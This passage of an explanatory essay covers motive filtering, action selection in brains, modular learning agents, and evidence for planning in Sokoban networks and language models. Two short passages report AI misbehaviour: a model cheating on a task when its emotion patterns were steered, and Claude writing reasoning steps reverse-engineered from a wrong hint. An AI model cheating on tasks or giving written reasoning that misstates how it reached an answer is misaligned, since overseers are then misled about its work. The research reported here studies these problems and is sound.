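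Some invented numbers show how the filter would work. The nursemaid is planning how to move babies out of a crowded area, and her threshold is 6. A signal that a baby is near a ditch has an insistence of 20 divided by the baby's distance from the edge in metres. A signal about a low battery has an insistence of 100 divided by the percentage of charge left.

A nanny reports that baby A has 20% of its charge left. The signal's insistence is 5, so the filter blocks it. Another nanny reports that baby B is two metres from a ditch. This signal's insistence is 10, so it gets through. The nursemaid suspends her planning, orders the nanny to pick up B, and then resumes planning. When she finishes, her threshold falls to 3. The next signal about A gets through, and she starts to plan its recharge.

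The agent also has to decide which plan to work out first. If the recharging plan will take three minutes to work out and has to be ready in three and a half, spending a minute on another plan first, even an easy one, would make it late. If the other plan can wait ten minutes, the agent can complete both by starting with the recharging plan.

The filter can also fail fatally by blocking a signal that would have saved a baby. It lets a signal about B interrupt the nursemaid, although B is standing still at the edge of one ditch and is in no immediate danger. Meanwhile, baby C is four metres from another ditch and running towards it at a metre a second. The signal about C has an insistence of only 5, so the filter blocks it. Three seconds later C is a metre from the edge, and a new signal gets through with an insistence of 20. C falls in a second later, before the nearest nanny, who needs two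 seconds, can get there.

A threshold of 4 would have let the first signal about C through, but it would also have let a signal about A interrupt her, even though A could wait. Taking speed into account would prevent this accident, but the rule would still leave out other things, such as the distance to the nearest nanny, and each addition would make it slower. Beaudoin and Sloman accept that a filter has to be fallible because it has to be quick.

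The filter also led Sloman to a different view of emotion from Simon's. Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright (1994), in *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes*, connect some emotional states with "perturbances", in which a person partly loses control of their attention. For example, someone who has decided to stop thinking about a quarrel may find that it keeps coming back. On this account, the motive is so insistent that it still gets through the filter after the person has assessed it and decided to do nothing. Perturbance describes grief and jealousy better than a single interruption does. It also requires meta-management, because an agent can lose control of its thinking only if it tries to direct it.

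Beaudoin's 1994 doctoral thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents*, developed the proposal into NML1, a detailed design for the nursemaid. The thesis described how she would represent goals and which processes would generate, filter, assess and schedule them, but it mainly produced a design, not a finished program. Sloman and colleagues described their work that year as "broad and shallow", because it combined many abilities but implemented most of them only in outline. Ian Wright later built MINDER1, a simpler working agent of this kind.

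The case for a variable filter therefore rests mostly on design arguments. It would be more convincing if someone ran the same nursemaid simulation with a variable threshold, a fixed threshold and no filter, increased the number of babies in each version, and compared how many survived.

### Central and distributed selection

An animal with several active motives needs a way to keep them from all moving its limbs at once. One solution is mutual inhibition, in which each motive suppresses all the others. The strongest motive suppresses the others most, which weakens their effect on it, so a small lead quickly becomes decisive. With n motives, this takes n(n − 1) connections, while a central selector takes only 2n, one to the selector and one back for each motive.

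Ten motives need 90 connections with mutual inhibition and 20 with a central selector. An eleventh motive adds 20 connections with mutual inhibition and two with a selector. With three motives, both arrangements need six, so a selector saves wiring only in an animal with more than three motives. These counts leave out the wiring inside the selector, which still has to compare the motives. It may also use mutual inhibition, but over very short distances, where connections take up little space and use little energy.

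Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, are a selector of this kind in vertebrates. Their output parts constantly inhibit the areas that produce movement. When one request for action is stronger than the others, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting its route to the muscles and keep inhibiting the rest.

A good selector also has to avoid dithering. Suppose an animal has a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 9, and each mouthful of food reduces its hunger by 2. If it always serves the stronger need, it will leave for water after one mouthful and soon have to come back. If its current activity gets a bonus of 4, it will take three mouthfuls before it leaves. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia could provide this bonus through feedback that strengthens the winning request.

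Several kinds of evidence support the proposal. The basal ganglia receive signals from almost the entire cortex, as a central selector would need to. When experimenters used a drug to keep part of a rat's basal ganglia from inhibiting movement, the rat couldn't resist turning towards anything that touched its whiskers and trying to bite it. When the inhibition can't be lifted, animals hardly move unless a stimulus is especially strong. We would expect these failures if the selector could no longer block actions or could no longer let them through.

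The details are less settled. According to the standard picture, one pathway through the basal ganglia promotes actions and another suppresses them. Li and Jin (2023), in *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, recorded and manipulated both pathways in mice that had learned a choice task. The promoting pathway affected choice linearly, but the effect of the suppressing pathway rose and then fell, depending on its inputs and the state of the network. Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020), in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, showed that a simulated network can select actions even when the two pathways overlap heavily, as they do in monkeys. This does not show that selection is the circuit's main function in a living brain.

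Selection also happens outside the basal ganglia, and Redgrave and colleagues never claimed otherwise. *A Computational Model of Dual Competition* attributes decisions to competition in both the basal ganglia and the cortex, and reports that tests on monkeys confirmed one of the model's predictions. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space*, reports that infant rats can switch between some behaviours before their basal ganglia have developed, as can animals that have lost the whole forebrain. He suggests that an older selector in the brainstem makes this possible. Many fish also have a pair of giant nerve cells that may silence competing actions during an escape, which would be a very fast form of the interruption Simon described.

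Prescott asks whether central selection is a forced move, meaning that any sufficiently complex animal would have to evolve it. Jellyfish mostly manage without it. In one species, the neural networks for swimming and feeding have few connections between them. A flatworm has a simple brain that coordinates the parts of its feeding behaviour and ends feeding when the gut is full. In experiments, flatworms without their brains could still pass food to their mouths, but they no longer turned their bodies to seize it, and they kept feeding after their guts were full.

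Prescott thinks central selection may have become necessary when animals evolved two matching sides that could work against each other, and again when vertebrate brains grew too large for dense wiring. The second argument is stronger, because long connections are a burden in any large brain. But it supports any design that reduces wiring, including a hierarchy of small selectors, and the vertebrate brain seems to contain something like this.

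### One learner or several?

A selector needs alternatives to choose between, which could come from separate learners, one for each of the agent's needs. An agent could instead learn a single policy that takes all its needs into account. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared these arrangements in a simple simulated world.

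Each agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Four internal variables, like levels of food and water in the body, fell a little with every step and rose when the agent reached the matching resource. The agent had to keep each variable close to a target of 5. It started with all four at 0.5 and had 30,000 steps to learn.

The single learner received a reward whenever its overall need fell. If g<sub>i</sub> is the gap between variable i and its target, the overall need was

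D = √(g<sub>1</sub><sup>4</sup> + g<sub>2</sub><sup>4</sup> + g<sub>3</sub><sup>4</sup> + g<sub>4</sub><sup>4</sup>)

The modular agent had four learners, each rewarded only for reducing its own need, g<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>. Large gaps count for more in both versions. For instance, narrowing a gap from 4 to 3 earns 7 points, while narrowing it from 2 to 1 earns 3. The two agents had about the same number of adjustable parameters in total.

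Each of the four learners estimated the value of every possible move, and the agent chose the move with the highest total. This allows compromise. If the food learner values left at 5, ahead at 4 and right at 0, and the water learner values them at 0, 4 and 5, their totals are 5, 8 and 5. The agent goes ahead, although neither learner ranks that move first.

The single learner needed a long period of random moves at the start to do well. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modular agent's learners explore for one another. When thirst controls the body, the food learner also learns about the places the agent visits.

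Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three variables steady, but the single learner did not clearly recover. The reward formula may be part of the reason. With one gap stuck at 15, narrowing another from 2 to 1 lowers D by only about 0.03 instead of 3, so the single learner's reward is almost a hundred times smaller, while the modular agent's learner still earns the full 3. This test therefore shows an advantage in keeping rewards separate, but doesn't show that the agent needs separate networks. A single network whose reward added the four needs would be a useful comparison.

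The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in various environments. Modular agents also coped better as the number of needs increased. The paper suggests that these advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". But the simulations show only that a modular design can help a learner, not that human minds have one.

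The 2022 agents were also short-sighted. They halved the value of a reward for every step of delay, so a reward ten steps away counted for less than a thousandth of its full value. The researchers chose this setting because it suited the single learner best, so the comparison was fair to that learner. But we can't tell from the experiment how a modular agent would manage goals that take days, or needs that no single move can balance.

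### Does every motive serve a reward?

Both of these agents learn from reward, and many researchers think all motivation works this way. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal can be understood as maximising a total of numerical rewards. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the idea to bodies with conflicting needs, which are rewarded for keeping their internal states near the proper levels.

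Sloman rejected this as a general account in a 2009 article, *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*. He argued that an agent can have a mechanism that detects a condition and creates a motive without any expectation of reward. A kitten that sees a string move may start to chase it because such a mechanism is built into kittens. Evolution could have kept the mechanism because kittens that chased things became better hunters, but the kitten doesn't need to know this or feel any benefit. The benefit may also come months later, when a learner would find it very hard to connect it with chasing the string.

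A defender of reward can answer that evolution made the chase itself rewarding. The kitten then gets its reward at once and can improve through ordinary learning. Engineers do something similar when they give a program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The reply is good because it explains both why the kitten starts chasing and how it gets better at it.

Sloman's best response is that someone can invent a reward for any behaviour after seeing it. If a kitten chases string, we can say that chasing earns one point, but this adds nothing unless a signal in the kitten actually works as a reward. One test would be to block the signals it learns from. If reward maintains the chasing, the kitten should gradually lose interest. If a built-in trigger maintains it, the kitten should keep chasing but improve more slowly. Both may well be involved, with a trigger starting the behaviour and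 rewards refining it.

The reward view also seems to explain how motives can be compared. Redgrave and colleagues say that a central selector needs a "common currency" to compare them. Beaudoin and Sloman deny that people can rank all their goals on one scale. An administrator may oppose any proposal that discriminates unfairly, without giving fairness a number. They add that a single scale would make preferences transitive, so anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C, and they say real preferences aren't like this.

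Their argument is weaker than it looks, because inconsistent choices could also come from a single scale that changes with mood or context. But the two positions are compatible. A selector has to compare how strong the motives are at the moment, which any brain can do by comparing levels of activity. This doesn't imply that the agent has a lasting measure of how much health is worth in units of friendship.

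### What do we know about motives in language models?

Language models don't get hungry, but training could still have given them something like motives. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, and checked whether the choices fitted a single scale. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average value μ<sub>x</sub> and some random variation σ<sub>x</sub>, and

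P(model chooses x over y) = Φ[(μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>)]

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. If the average values are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, a language model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time. The choices of more capable models fitted such a scale better and were more often transitive.

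Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences models express can depend heavily on how researchers ask. A model forced to choose between two outcomes can appear to have a preference even if it would have given a neutral answer when allowed to. This casts more doubt on conclusions about particular values than on the finding that larger models answer one kind of question more consistently. Even that consistency may arise partly because models learn from human writing how people usually rank things.

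In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to emotion concepts such as desperation and calm. When they strengthened or weakened these patterns, the model's preferences changed, and so did how often it behaved badly, for example by cheating on a task. The patterns therefore affect behaviour and don't merely accompany emotional words. But they mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, so they aren't good evidence of a lasting mood, and the experiments don't show that the model feels anything.

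The work on preferences provides some evidence that models have one thing the nursemaid needs, a way to compare outcomes. The work on emotion shows that an internal state can change which action a model chooses. Neither shows that a model generates its own motives while doing something else, estimates their insistence, or filters them with a threshold that rises when it is busy. When a model is asked about two outcomes, the question supplies the comparison, whereas the nursemaid has to notice that there is something to compare.

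Engineers often put some of the missing parts in the harness. A step limit serves as Simon's "impatience", and a limit on failed attempts serves as his "discouragement". A harness can also queue new messages or interrupt the model when an urgent one arrives. The whole agent may therefore manage several goals even if the trained model doesn't.

Researchers could test the model's own contribution by giving an agent a long task and placing unrelated but important information in its tool results, such as a warning that a disk is nearly full. They could vary the urgency of the warning and the difficulty of the main task separately, without changing the harness. If the agent ignored mild warnings only when the main task was hard, and still responded to severe ones, it would be acting as if it had a variable filter. To find out whether it had one, they would need to look for an internal estimate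 of insistence and check whether changing it changed which warnings interrupted the task.

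## When is planning worth its cost, and do trained networks plan?

Once an agent has settled which motive to serve, it can do what worked last time, or it can plan. To plan, it must represent at least two possible actions, predict what each would lead to, evaluate those outcomes, and choose based on the evaluation.

Watching an agent seldom shows whether it plans. Suppose two rats turn left at a fork and find food. The first turns left because that has led to food before. The second represents both branches, predicts food only on the left, and goes there. If both rats then see an experimenter move the food to the right-hand branch, the second turns right at once, while the first keeps turning left until it learns that the food is no longer there. Even this test can mislead, because a rat might have a habit of going wherever it last saw food.

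### Where planning helps a hunted animal

The earlier calculation with a reflex and a planner assumed that the planner was right more often, but in nature that depends on the surroundings. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulated a prey animal that had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 squares to reach safety, at least 14 moves away. A predator moved about one and a half times as fast, heading for the prey three quarters of the time and otherwise moving at random.

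One kind of prey planned before every move. It imagined sequences of its own moves and the predator's replies, covering up to 5,000 states, which let it look about six moves ahead. The other kind acted from habit. It picked from a library of complete paths that had earlier brought planning prey to safety, favouring those that had worked well, and followed its chosen path to the end whatever the predator did.

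The first world was open, like the middle of a lake, and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Prey that saw further survived more often and gained more from planning further ahead. But prey that acted from habit did about as well as the best planners at every visual range. Nearly all the successful paths were alike and ran along the edge of the grid, so a planner had little to discover.

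In the second world, only obstacles limited what the prey could see. Planning clearly beat habit at moderate levels of clutter, when obstacles covered roughly 8% to 15% of the squares. With fewer or more obstacles, the two did not differ significantly. Heavy clutter leaves few routes to choose from, but a patchy landscape offers several, and the best one depends on where the predator goes next. Planning prey in these landscapes hid behind obstacles and lured the predator the wrong way. The prey lost most of this advantage when Mugan and MacIver restricted their vision to a few squares, because they often had to guess where the predator was.

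A third kind of prey followed habits in poorly connected areas, such as corridors, and planned only when it entered or crossed a well-connected one. Its survival rate was not significantly different from that of prey that planned before every move. Rats may do something similar. When a rat pauses at a difficult fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, represents places further along the path.

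### From water to land

Mugan and MacIver used these results to suggest why planning evolved. When vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago, they could see roughly a hundred times further than in water. *A short natural history of mental time travels* explains that most of what a fish can see is already within striking range, so it needs a quick escape more than a good plan. Land also had patchy vegetation. Mugan and MacIver compared the gaps between obstacles in their simulated worlds with those in real habitats seen from above. The worlds that favoured planning resembled savannas, whereas open water and coral reefs resembled worlds in which habit was enough.

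The simulations support part of this account by showing that distant vision and patchy cover can make planning valuable, but they leave out the time planning takes. The predator moved once per turn whether the prey had imagined one state or 5,000. The prey also had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour. Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that they idealised a great deal.

The alternative to planning was also unusually rigid, because the prey followed a fixed path even as a predator ran towards it. An animal that doesn't plan could still respond to the predator's current position, for example by moving behind the nearest obstacle. Comparing the planner with prey that had learned rules of this kind would show how much of the advantage comes from imagining the future and how much from responding to the present.

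Living animals fit this account only loosely. Many reptiles live on land and see well, but there is less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning also needs a large or fast brain, since the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Among invertebrates, they say the best evidence of planning comes from jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. Both have unusually sharp eyes, but cephalopods live in the sea, so the evidence links planning more closely to good vision than to life on land. Mugan and MacIver also think planning probably began with targets that stay still, such as an insect nest that an early mammal could find by smell. Their argument about land applies to planning around things that move, which they think came later.

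### How often should an agent reconsider?

The planning prey made a new plan after every move. When thinking takes time away from acting, an agent may do better to keep a plan for a while, even if it is slightly out of date. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world to study this trade-off and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). In it, a robot moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes, which appear and disappear without warning. The experimenter can adjust how fast the world changes and how the robot divides its time between thinking and acting.

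*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare "bold" agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, because cautious agents spent much of their time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning was quick, because bold agents kept walking towards holes that had disappeared.

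A rough calculation shows how the two factors combine. Suppose planning takes as long as p steps, the target hole has a small probability h of vanishing at each step, and the agent reconsiders every k steps. It spends p/k steps' worth of time on planning for each step it takes. When a hole vanishes, the agent walks on for about k/2 steps before it notices. The total loss per step is therefore about

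p/k + hk/2

which is smallest when

k = √(2p/h)

If planning takes two steps and the hole has a 1% chance of vanishing at each step, the agent should reconsider every 20 steps. If holes vanish four times as often, the agent should reconsider every 10 steps. If planning takes four times as long instead, the agent should reconsider every 40 steps. The formula ignores new holes that open nearby and anything that happens while the agent is planning.

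However, reconsidering plans on a fixed schedule is seldom the best policy. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsidered when something relevant happened, such as the target vanishing or a closer hole appearing. This worked better than blind commitment because noticing such an event takes much less work than making a new plan. The robot nursemaid's filter saved work in the same way, but for motives instead of plans. Pollack and other researchers later repeated and extended the experiments in a richer Tileworld, and again found that the value of filtering depended strongly on the environment.

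### A network that nobody taught to plan

In Tileworld and the predator simulations, programmers wrote the planner. It is harder to tell whether a network without a built-in planner has learned to plan. Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error. "Model-free" means they gave it no simulator of the game and no procedure for searching through future moves. The network, called DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In its main version, three layers update this memory, and all three run three times before each move.

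After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels. A network built to simulate future positions solved 84%, and two others with structures modeled on planning procedures solved fewer than 60%. After training on levels with four boxes, DRC performed almost as well on levels with seven.

The most suggestive result came from forcing the network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network kept updating its memory, and it then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A stored table of responses would give the same answer regardless of the delay. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by such behaviour, and asked whether it would be right to deny that a network plans if it imitates a planner almost perfectly. But the extra time could help for another reason, such as the memory needing several steps to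 settle, and deciding between these explanations requires examining what happens inside the network.

### Reading and changing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with their own DRC network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them.

To look for plans, they used linear probes, which are simple programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's activity. One probe tried to tell, for each square, in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. In each layer, the network holds 32 numbers for a square, written g, and the probe learns a list of 32 weights, w<sub>k</sub>, for each answer k. It multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up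 the results, and chooses the answer with the highest score:

score<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> · g

A second probe did the same for the agent's own movements. Both performed far better than probes given only the board, so the network held information about its future moves that a simple program couldn't easily compute from the position. The predictions also tended to form complete routes from boxes to targets.

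A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity. Adding w<sub>k</sub> to g pushes the network towards representing answer k. For example, suppose g had two numbers instead of 32 and was (2, 1.5), with weights of (1, 0) for "up" and (0, 1) for "right". The scores would be 2 for "up" and 1.5 for "right". Adding the weights for "right" would change g to (2, 2.5), giving "right" the higher score.

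They tested this on levels with a short route and a longer one. The network normally took the short route. Changing its activity on a few squares made it take the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and push a box the long way round in 56% to 81%. Changes of a similar size in random directions worked much less often, in about 30% of cases for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's. The plans found in the network's activity therefore helped cause its moves.

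Extra thinking time improved the plans themselves. When the agent stood still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the probes first decoded its plans reliably. These findings make it much less likely that extra time helped only by letting the memory settle.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes from examples that Bush and colleagues selected, whereas they measured the effect of changing a plan over hundreds of levels. In some examples, the network plans a route that turns out to be blocked and replaces it with a longer one. In others, it extends several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which they compare to a parallel two-way search.

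### Pacing before an irreversible move

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied the same design on harder levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activity it read altered the next move as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the change worked for any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. Changing the activity read by the probe for the agent's own movements had much less effect, so the network seems to plan mainly in terms of where the boxes should go.

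They also found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle before an important push. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they trained a network that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced some of the circling with standing still. The agent had apparently learned to delay acting so that it had more time to plan.

The network lost 0.1 points for each step and earned 10 for finishing a level, so gaining time by circling for four steps lost it 0.4 points. Ignoring the smaller rewards for single boxes, circling was worthwhile if it raised the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. Training encouraged circling when it raised the score and discouraged it otherwise, without anyone programming this calculation into the network.

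But Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches. They define search as generating several plans, evaluating them, and choosing the one with the highest value. They looked for a representation of each plan's value and couldn't find one. Extra thinking time also didn't help most on the levels where a standard search program had to examine the most positions. They have low confidence in this conclusion because the network could be using a kind of search they didn't look for.

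### How the plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), traced much of the mechanism without probes. Each layer of the memory has 32 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. Many channels stand for a direction. If a "right" channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box right when the box is there.

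Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 7, to the right. The finished plan needs "right" on squares 1 to 6. The network first activates the channel for "right" at squares 1 and 6. Small sets of weights, which the researchers call plan-extension kernels, then spread the activity inward one square at a time from both ends, first to squares 2 and 5, then to 3 and 4, where the two halves meet. Working from only one end would take about twice as many rounds. This example is simplified, since the real network has several channels for each direction.

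If a wall blocks the corridor, the network puts a negative value there. The same kernels carry this value back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the plan usually continues straight until something blocks it. When two paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

Changing the mechanism had the effects this account predicts. When the researchers erased the information that 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the proportion of levels solved fell by about 58%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by about 11%, while doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by about 41%. Making the kernels 1.4 times as strong stabilised longer paths and allowed a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers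 also found path channels and kernels in four other networks they had trained separately.

This network meets the four requirements, though it evaluates plans crudely. The candidates are segments of path, and the kernels contain a prediction of where each push will take a box. Blocked paths fade and stronger paths suppress weaker ones, so the choice of move depends on how each path has fared. Nobody has found an estimate in the network of how good a whole plan is, which search in the stricter 2024 sense would require. The theorems about world models show only that an observer could extract predictions from a capable agent, but this network also uses some of its predictions, those in the kernels, to build its plan.

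### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether a language model, which produces one token at a time, looks ahead. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers found internal features (patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model didn't improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme.

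Suppressing the "rabbit" feature at the line break made the model write a different line that led up to "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases, and it often rebuilt the rest of the sentence so that the new ending made sense. Making the change anywhere else had no effect on the final word.

The model had therefore chosen an ending in advance and written towards it. That is good evidence of a plan, but weaker evidence of planning in the full sense. Two candidate endings were present, but the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted how a line with each ending would turn out and compared the results. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some features, or the model may plan only some of the time.

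*What's the plan?* (2026) suggests that the result doesn't hold for every model. It compares Google's Gemma2 9B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which both have an internal feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". In Gemma, the feature is also active at the end of the first line, where the model could plan a rhyme, but not at the end of the second line, where no rhyme is due. Strengthening it at the first line break steers the next line towards that rhyme. In Llama, the corresponding feature shows no special activity at the line break, and strengthening it there doesn't steer the rhyme. Llama may choose its rhymes later or prepare them somewhere else, so this is evidence only against planning at the line break.

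*Where's the Plan?* (2026) proposes stricter terms for such findings. A position holds a "planning-compatible" representation if a probe can read the coming rhyme much better there than at other positions. It counts as a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme redirects the model to that rhyme. The distinction matters because "fright" already contains the sound that the next line needs, so a probe just after it could succeed by detecting that word, even if the model has planned nothing.

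### Plans that a model writes down

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, often including a numbered plan. Researchers can read this plan without a probe, but they still have to test whether it guides the model's actions, since the model could choose each action for other reasons. They can do so by altering one step of the plan and checking whether the action changes.

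Anthropic found that when researchers gave Claude a difficult calculation and a wrong hint about the result, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would end there. The written steps did not produce the answer, although a reader would have assumed they did.

Written plans sometimes help, as they did for the weaker models in Fan and colleagues' coding tests. The stronger models may not have needed a written list to keep track of what to do. A written plan can also help just by giving the model a record of what it has already done, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model compared alternatives.

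### Does planning need a module of its own?

The Sokoban network shows that an agent can plan without a separate planning module built by engineers. The Common Model assumes that people plan this way too. But the network's channels specialized during training, so that some hold the plan and eight others pick the next move from it. A diagram of these functions would show something like a planner and an action selector, even though both run on the same layers.

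The designers had also supplied part of what planning needs by giving the network a memory that matched the board and letting it update that memory several times before each move. Networks with a flat memory did much worse. One solved only 74% of the levels, and another did not improve with extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a second game, but they say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment. Results from the rhyming models suggest that a more general network can at least prepare for a word several steps ahead.

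A separate planner can still turn a lot of extra computing time into better results. On the hardest Sokoban levels, a larger version of Guez and colleagues' network solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of computing. A conventional search program, guided by a smaller version of the network, took ten hours but solved 94%. By contrast, the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024 did slightly worse when given more than about 16 extra computation steps.

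A separate planner would also be easier to adapt. If the rules changed so that the player could pull boxes, a programmer could add pulling to a search program's simulator, and the program could plan pulls immediately. The trained network stores its knowledge of pushing in the same weights that extend its plans, so it would probably need more training before it could plan pulls.

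## Why is attention limited, and does the limit arise in machines?

An agent has to keep several possibilities in mind to plan, but by most estimates human working memory holds only three or four items. People also miss things in plain sight when they are concentrating on something else. In one experiment, about half the people counting passes in a basketball game failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through it.

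Psychologists use "attention" to mean selecting some information for thought and action at the expense of the rest. But in a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention is an operation that moves information from one part of a text to another.

### The operation in a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each of its layers updates these lists. For an attention operation, the layer computes three shorter lists from each token's numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and combines the values in those proportions:

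output = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>, where w<sub>j</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>i</sub> e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> and s<sub>j</sub> = q · k<sub>j</sub> / √d

Here q is the current token's query, k<sub>j</sub> and v<sub>j</sub> are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of a key. For example, in the sentence "Anna put the milk in the fridge because it was warm", the score s at "it" might be 2 for "milk" and 0 for "Anna" and "fridge". If we ignore the other words, "milk" gets about 79% of the weight, and "Anna" and "fridge" get about 11% each. The list for "it" therefore receives mostly information about the milk.

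Tokens compete for weight within one such operation. But a large model runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer, so one head can retrieve information about the milk while another retrieves information about Anna. The operation therefore doesn't limit a language model the way attention limits a person. If a model has a bottleneck, it must be in how the model uses the information it retrieves.

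### How tight is the human limit?

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how much information people convey through their actions. A fast typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Written English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second, equivalent to choosing once a second among 1,024 equally likely options. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other activities, such as speaking and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. They estimated that the senses take in far more, about a billion bits a second.

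The estimate depends on what counts as behaviour. Two keystrokes count as the same if they produce the same letter, even though the fingers move slightly differently each time. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out fast, unconscious control of the body. Someone who talks while crossing a rocky beach constantly adjusts dozens of muscles, and a transcript would include none of this. The estimate is more convincing as a limit on deliberate choices than on everything the brain does.

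Scarce neural resources are one possible cause, since the brain doesn't have enough energy to keep most of its neurons highly active at once. But scarcity alone doesn't explain why the limit is so tight that people struggle to do two simple sums at once. Zheng and Meister point out that a single neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as their estimate for a whole person.

Simon, who argued that an agent with several motives needs a way to interrupt itself, traced the limit on attention to coordination. Parts of a mind that don't depend on one another can work in parallel, so a person can breathe and read at the same time. When one part's result changes what another should do, a serial process has to put their work in order. A cook can stir with one hand and pour with the other, but needs a single plan to keep the jug over the pan. This explains well why an agent with one body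 needs serial control. It works less well for the two sums, which are unrelated and so need no coordination.

### Sharing speeds learning and causes interference

In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021), Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen offer an explanation that covers unrelated tasks. They argue that the brain uses the same internal representations for many tasks because this speeds up learning, and that tasks which share representations interfere with each other when someone attempts them at the same time.

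Imagine a small network that takes pictures and spoken words as input and can respond by speaking or pressing a key. It has to learn four tasks: naming the animal in a picture, pressing that animal's key, and doing the same two things for an animal mentioned in speech. All four tasks can go through one shared layer with a unit for "cat" and a unit for "dog". The network then needs four sets of connections: from pictures to the layer, from sounds to the layer, from the layer to speech, and from the layer to the keys. If each set takes 1,000 examples to learn, the network needs 4,000 examples. Once it has learned any three of the tasks, it can do the fourth without practice.

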